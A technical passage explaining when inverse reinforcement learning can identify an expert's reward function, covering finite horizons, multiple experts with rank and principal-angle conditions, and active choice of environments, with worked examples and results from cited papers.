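With n states and k actions, this gives n(k − 1) equations for n unknowns. If there are many actions, a reward that includes effort will usually violate some of these equations, so the observer can tell that her assumption is false. With only two actions the check is weak, and the commute has just one real choice, so the assumption always passes. When no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the values that fit best by least squares. This keeps the learned reward's dependence on actions small, but the expert's true reward may depend on them heavily.

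Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can also hurt performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1839.8 when its reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it could not. Fu and colleagues do not explain the drop, but it may have occurred because the state alone could not express what the expert was rewarded for.

### Learning from behaviour near a deadline

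Another assumption, which allows rewards to depend on actions, is that the expert has a known number of steps, called the horizon, and that her reward function stays the same throughout. Her behaviour then changes as the end approaches, because she has fewer steps left to plan for.

For example, let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose nothing has any value after the deadline. With one decision left, the expert chooses between actions A and B equally often, so their immediate rewards are equal. With two decisions left, she chooses A 71 per cent of the time. The immediate rewards have not changed, so the difference must come from the value of the next state. The log odds of choosing A are 0.9, so the state A leads to is worth 0.9/γ = 1 more than the state B leads to. If the expert had no deadline, the observer could not separate immediate and future reward in this way.

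Kim and colleagues worked out when this succeeds for an entropy-regularised expert in a deterministic environment. The probability that the expert follows a trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward, so an observer can infer these totals, up to a constant, from her behaviour. To split the totals into rewards for single steps, the observer needs a varied enough set of trajectories. The set is varied enough if, at some time t, the expert could be in any state and take any action, and the horizon is at least 2t.

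The method fails if the environment forces the agent through groups of states in a fixed rotation. One can then add c to every reward in one group and subtract c/γ from every reward in the next, and the two changes cancel no matter what the agent does. If the agent can get from any state to any other, a single state where it can stay put is enough to break the rotation. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let the mouse stand still.

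The horizon can be short in a small environment. Cao and colleagues consider three states in which A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The agent can return to A in two or three steps, and since these numbers have no common factor greater than 1, the environment does not force it into a fixed cycle. A horizon of 7 is enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

Their Theorem 4 extends the result to random outcomes, a case Kim and colleagues had left open. It requires that the agent be able to reach every state at the same time step, and that different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different amounts of time in each state. If only the first condition holds, the reward remains ambiguous.

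This approach needs more data than one long trajectory, because the observer has to see many separate episodes to estimate the expert's choices for each number of steps remaining. She also has to know what the final state is worth to the expert. Most importantly, the reward function must stay the same at every step. If it can change between steps, the old ambiguity returns, with a free number for each state at every step before the deadline.

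## How many environments, and how different, make a reward transferable?

A second environment can supply information that the first one lacks, even if the observer does not assume a state-only reward. Suppose she watches the cyclist under both railway timetables and assumes only that the reward depends on the state and the action. Let x be how much more the cyclist likes a step on the road than a step on the path, and let w be her reward for a step at the crossing. The reward at work is set to 0. Under the old timetable, the crossing takes one step and the log-odds of taking the road are 1.5, so

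x + 0.45w = 1.5

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this equation. Under the new timetable, a stop at the crossing lasts about 5.26 discounted steps on average. The cyclist takes the road on only 35 per cent of mornings, which gives log-odds of −0.63:

x + 2.37w = −0.63

The only solution to both equations is x = 2 and w = −1.11. The observer has recovered the penalty for the climb, along with a penalty of 1.11 for each step of delay. The cyclist's true reward is for arriving, but potential shaping turns it into a penalty for every step spent elsewhere. The learned reward therefore also predicts her choices under any other timetable.

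### Two experts with one reward

Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues generalises this calculation. Two entropy-regularised experts have the same reward on states and actions, but their dynamics, their discount factors or both differ. In each environment, the observer can't detect a change to the reward that has the form of averaged shaping. The theorem requires that only a constant change can escape detection in both environments. That is, if two functions w and w̃ of the state satisfy

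w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′) for every s and a

then at least one of them must be constant. The two policies then identify the reward up to a constant, unless no reward fits both. In that case the observer knows that one of her assumptions is false.

With n states and k actions, this condition gives nk equations for 2n unknowns, so two environments can be enough however many states there are. The commute narrowly fails the condition because the cyclist passes through home only once, so nothing determines the overall level of her two rewards there.

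Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the condition in a form that a computer can check:

rank [E − γ₁T₁, E − γ₂T₂] = 2n − 1

T₁ and T₂ are the tables of transition probabilities, with one row for each state and action, and E is a matrix that copies each state's value into the rows for all its actions. The rank is the number of independent columns. There are 2n columns, but the rank is at most 2n − 1 because constants are undetectable, which always leaves one dependence among the columns. Rolland and colleagues proved that the condition is both necessary and sufficient.

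Cao and colleagues recovered a reward numerically in randomly generated environments but did not check whether their condition held. Rolland and colleagues ran a similar test with 18 states and 5 actions, and found the maximum rank of 35 in all 100 random cases. They also recovered an action-dependent reward in a 100-square grid, using two experts whose moves went astray with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 respectively.

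Two experts in the same environment can be enough if one discounts future rewards less than the other. Rolland and colleagues found that this works in exactly those environments where a single expert could identify a reward that depends only on the state. The actions must differ enough in their effects, but with two experts the reward can also depend on actions. The theory requires the observer to know both discount factors exactly.

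These results use how often the entropy-regularised expert chooses each action. As Cao and colleagues note, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can also learn from perfectly optimal experts by watching them in several suitably chosen environments. This identifies a state-only reward up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. The observer can't detect the scale factor because it never changes which action is best.

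Two environments are not generally enough if the reward can depend arbitrarily on the next state. They determine at most two average rewards for each state and action, so if there are three or more possible next states, some redistribution of rewards among them still fits both experts' behavior.

### When is partial identification enough?

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) proved that exact transfer to any full-dimensional set of dynamics requires identifying the reward up to a constant. A set is full-dimensional if it contains some dynamics and every sufficiently small variation on them. So without restrictions on the reward, one expert is never enough for exact transfer, even to dynamics that differ only slightly from those of her own environment.

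Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can fully identify a reward in an environment with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what the agent does. The weather is an example. If the cyclist enjoys sunny days, her enjoyment adds the same amount to the value of all her options, so it never affects her choices. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent can't control the weather in the new environment either.

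They therefore also give a weaker condition for transfer to one particular environment. Any reward that fits the experts in the first two environments gives the optimal policy in a third exactly when watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward further. They tested this on a grid with random wind. After they observed four experts under different wind distributions, the reward was still ambiguous, but every reward that fitted those experts also led to optimal behaviour under other distributions. They conjecture that the number four reflects the number of possible wind directions.

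In a model of company investment, two experts gave a rank of only 552 out of a possible 799. The learned reward still transferred to a market where productivity shocks were 30 times as large as in the calmer of the two training markets. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, the same two experts were enough to identify it exactly.

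### Why the rank condition fails with finite data

Suppose the new timetable had barely changed anything, so that a lowered barrier stayed down with probability 0.01. The second equation for the cyclist would become x + 0.454w = 1.4955. The two equations would still have exactly one solution, and the rank would be the same. But if the observer misjudged one of the log-odds by 0.01, her estimate of w would move by about 2.4, which is enough to make a dislike of waiting look like a liking for it. Under the real new timetable, the same error would move her estimate by only 0.005.

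Cao and colleagues had warned that their result would be unstable in such cases. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Example 3.3 shows how badly it can fail. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. Being in state 1 gives a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that choosing action 0 in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + β, where β is small.

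Suppose the observer learns the negative of the true reward. In the first environment the actions have no effect, so the expert chooses at random under either reward, and the negative fits perfectly. In the second environment the actions hardly matter. If β is 0.01, the expert chooses action 1 in state 0 about 50.2 per cent of the time under the true reward and 49.8 per cent under the negative. The rank condition still holds, as it does for every β above zero, but an observer deciding between the two rewards would pick the wrong one about one time in six, even after seeing 50,000 choices in that state.

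In a third environment, the agent can stay in state 0 by choosing action 0 there, and every other choice leads to state 1 or keeps it there. An expert with the true reward heads for state 1, while an agent with the negative reward stays in state 0 as long as it can. The agent loses about 4.81 of a possible 16.2, counting the total discounted reward with the randomness bonus and averaging over the two starting states. (The paper's formula for the third environment appears to contain a misprint, since these are the dynamics that produce its figure of 4.81.)

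The first two environments leave nearly the same ambiguity, even though state 0 is three times as likely in one as in the other, because an agent can barely affect that probability in either. Adding the same amount to the probability of state 0 for every state and action doesn't change which rewards fit the expert. To reduce the ambiguity, the environments have to differ in the effects of their actions.

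### Measuring the difference with principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a geometric measure. In the cyclist's case, each timetable gave a line of possible values for x and w, and the true values lay where the lines crossed. With real data, the observer knows only that the answer is close to both lines. It must be near the crossing point if the lines cross at a wide angle, but it could be far away if they are almost parallel. An answer within a distance d of both lines can be up to d/sin(θ/2) from the crossing point, where θ is the angle between the lines. For d = 0.1, this maximum is 0.2 at an angle of 60 degrees and 5.7 at 2 degrees.

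In larger environments, the ambiguities are subspaces with one dimension per state, and principal angles replace the single angle. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already used. The first is always zero here, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and the larger it is, the further the condition is from failing.

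Theorem 3.10 uses the second angle, θ₂. Suppose the observer has found a reward under which both experts are within ε̂ of optimal. This reward is then ε-transferable to all dynamics, with

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

The positive constants η and σ depend on the environments, the size of the rewards and the randomness of the experts. Two very different environments therefore allow transfer anywhere if the observer fits both experts closely enough.

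Theorem 3.11 covers a single expert and transfer to a similar environment. It uses the largest principal angle, θmax, between the old environment and the new one:

ε = (2/η) max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θmax)

D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the observer considers possible. More data can shrink the first term in the brackets but not the second, which depends on how much the environment has changed. D's presence fits the impossibility result of Skalse and colleagues, who showed that an arbitrarily small change in dynamics can do unlimited damage if rewards can be arbitrarily large.

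To test the two-expert result, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used a 36-square grid with four actions. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the wind pushed the agent an extra square with probability β. They used ten randomly chosen true rewards and varied β from 0.01 to 1 and the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to 1 million per expert. They then trained agents on the learned rewards in a grid with a south wind and in a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction than usual.

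Stronger winds gave a larger second angle, a more accurate reward and better transfer to both new grids. Transfer improved more in the grid with reassigned actions. The method needed a great many demonstrations for such a small problem. The researchers attribute this to overfitting and suggest restricting the form of the reward to reduce the number needed.

The theoretical guarantee is far more demanding than the experiment. For an entropy-regularised expert, the formula for ε includes the factor exp(2RH/τ), where R is the largest possible reward, H is 1/(1 − γ) and τ is the weight of the randomness bonus, written λ above. With R = 1, H = 10 and τ = 1, this factor is about 5 × 10⁸. To guarantee a shortfall below 0.1, the observer would need an ε̂ of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, even ignoring the other factors. The number of demonstrations required in the analysis grows as 1/ε̂², so she would need more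 than 10¹⁹ demonstrations.

The exponential arises because such an expert may take a bad action extremely rarely, and the observer then learns little about it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present their bounds as sufficient conditions for the worst case and leave open how far the bounds can be improved. The theorems explain why the angle between environments matters, but they offer little help in deciding how much data to collect.

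### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can alter the environment can look for the versions that reveal most about the reward. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) keep a set of candidate rewards with a probability for each. For every available environment, they find the policy that does best on average over the candidates. They calculate its regret, which is how far it falls short, on average, of the policy they would choose if they knew the true reward. The expert gives her next demonstration in the environment where this regret is largest.

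For example, suppose two candidates have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In one maze, the same route is best for both, so the regret is zero and a demonstration there would not help distinguish them. In another maze, the agent must choose between two goals. It picks the more likely one, and if the other candidate is true, it misses a reward 12 steps away. The regret is 0.3 × 0.9¹², or about 0.08, so the expert demonstrates in the second maze.

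Kleine Buening and colleagues combined this method with AIRL and tested the learned rewards in new versions of a maze and three simulated robots:

| Score in new environments | Maze | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copied policy | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

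Choosing the environments deliberately helped in the maze and probably with the swimmer. With the hopper and the half-cheetah, random environments worked about as well as chosen ones, so the benefit came from having several environments. The copied policy did best with the swimmer, presumably because the new versions required little change in behaviour.

Calculating regret takes a lot of computation, and the method has no guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs. Villin and colleagues address both problems. In each round, their learner picks one set of dynamics from a fixed list and requests one or more demonstrations under it. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with bounded weights, and that the expert is entropy-regularised with a known λ. If the assumed λ is wrong, the guarantees still hold, with an additional error that depends on how far the expert is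 from optimal under that λ.

In the warm-up phase, the learner goes through the list of dynamics in order until it has a rough estimate of every weight that can be learned from the list. In the active phase, it calculates how much the expert's policy under each of the dynamics would change if the weights changed slightly. If the policy would change a lot, a demonstration under those dynamics would be informative about those weights. The learner picks the dynamics that would add the most information about combinations of weights that earlier demonstrations left uncertain, then updates its estimate.

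After n rounds, the worst shortfall over the list is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of rounds therefore roughly halves it, whereas in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's earlier analysis, halving ε̂ took four times as many demonstrations. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. For dynamics not on the list, there is a further error that more rounds cannot reduce. It comes from combinations of weights that affect behaviour under those dynamics but not under any on the list, so reducing it requires a list that includes dynamics under which those combinations affect behaviour.

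In their first experiment, Villin and colleagues generated lists of ten random dynamics with 20 states and 5 actions. When all ten revealed the same information, the choice made no difference. They also tested more varied lists, learning from 100 demonstrations and measuring the worst shortfall over 1,000 unseen dynamics:

| Worst shortfall (× 100) | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
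| Active, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

On the evenly varied lists, almost all the improvement came from using several environments, and how the learner chose among them hardly mattered. Active choice helped when some dynamics were redundant and others unusual. In both columns, a reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the expert, contrary to the usual argument for learning rewards.

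The second experiment used lists of 100 mazes with 49 squares each. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the error that taking the mazes in turn reached after 100. The claimed fivefold saving comes from this version, which the 1/n guarantee doesn't cover. The version with a warm-up took about 60 demonstrations to catch up. Calculating the required warm-up depends on already knowing the reward, so the researchers set it to a third of the budget, which was probably too long.

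The active learner often chose mazes with no route to any goal. In such a maze, the simulated expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally good. This inference works because the simulated expert behaves exactly as the algorithm assumes. A person in the same maze might search methodically or give up, and the algorithm would then infer preferences that the person does not have.
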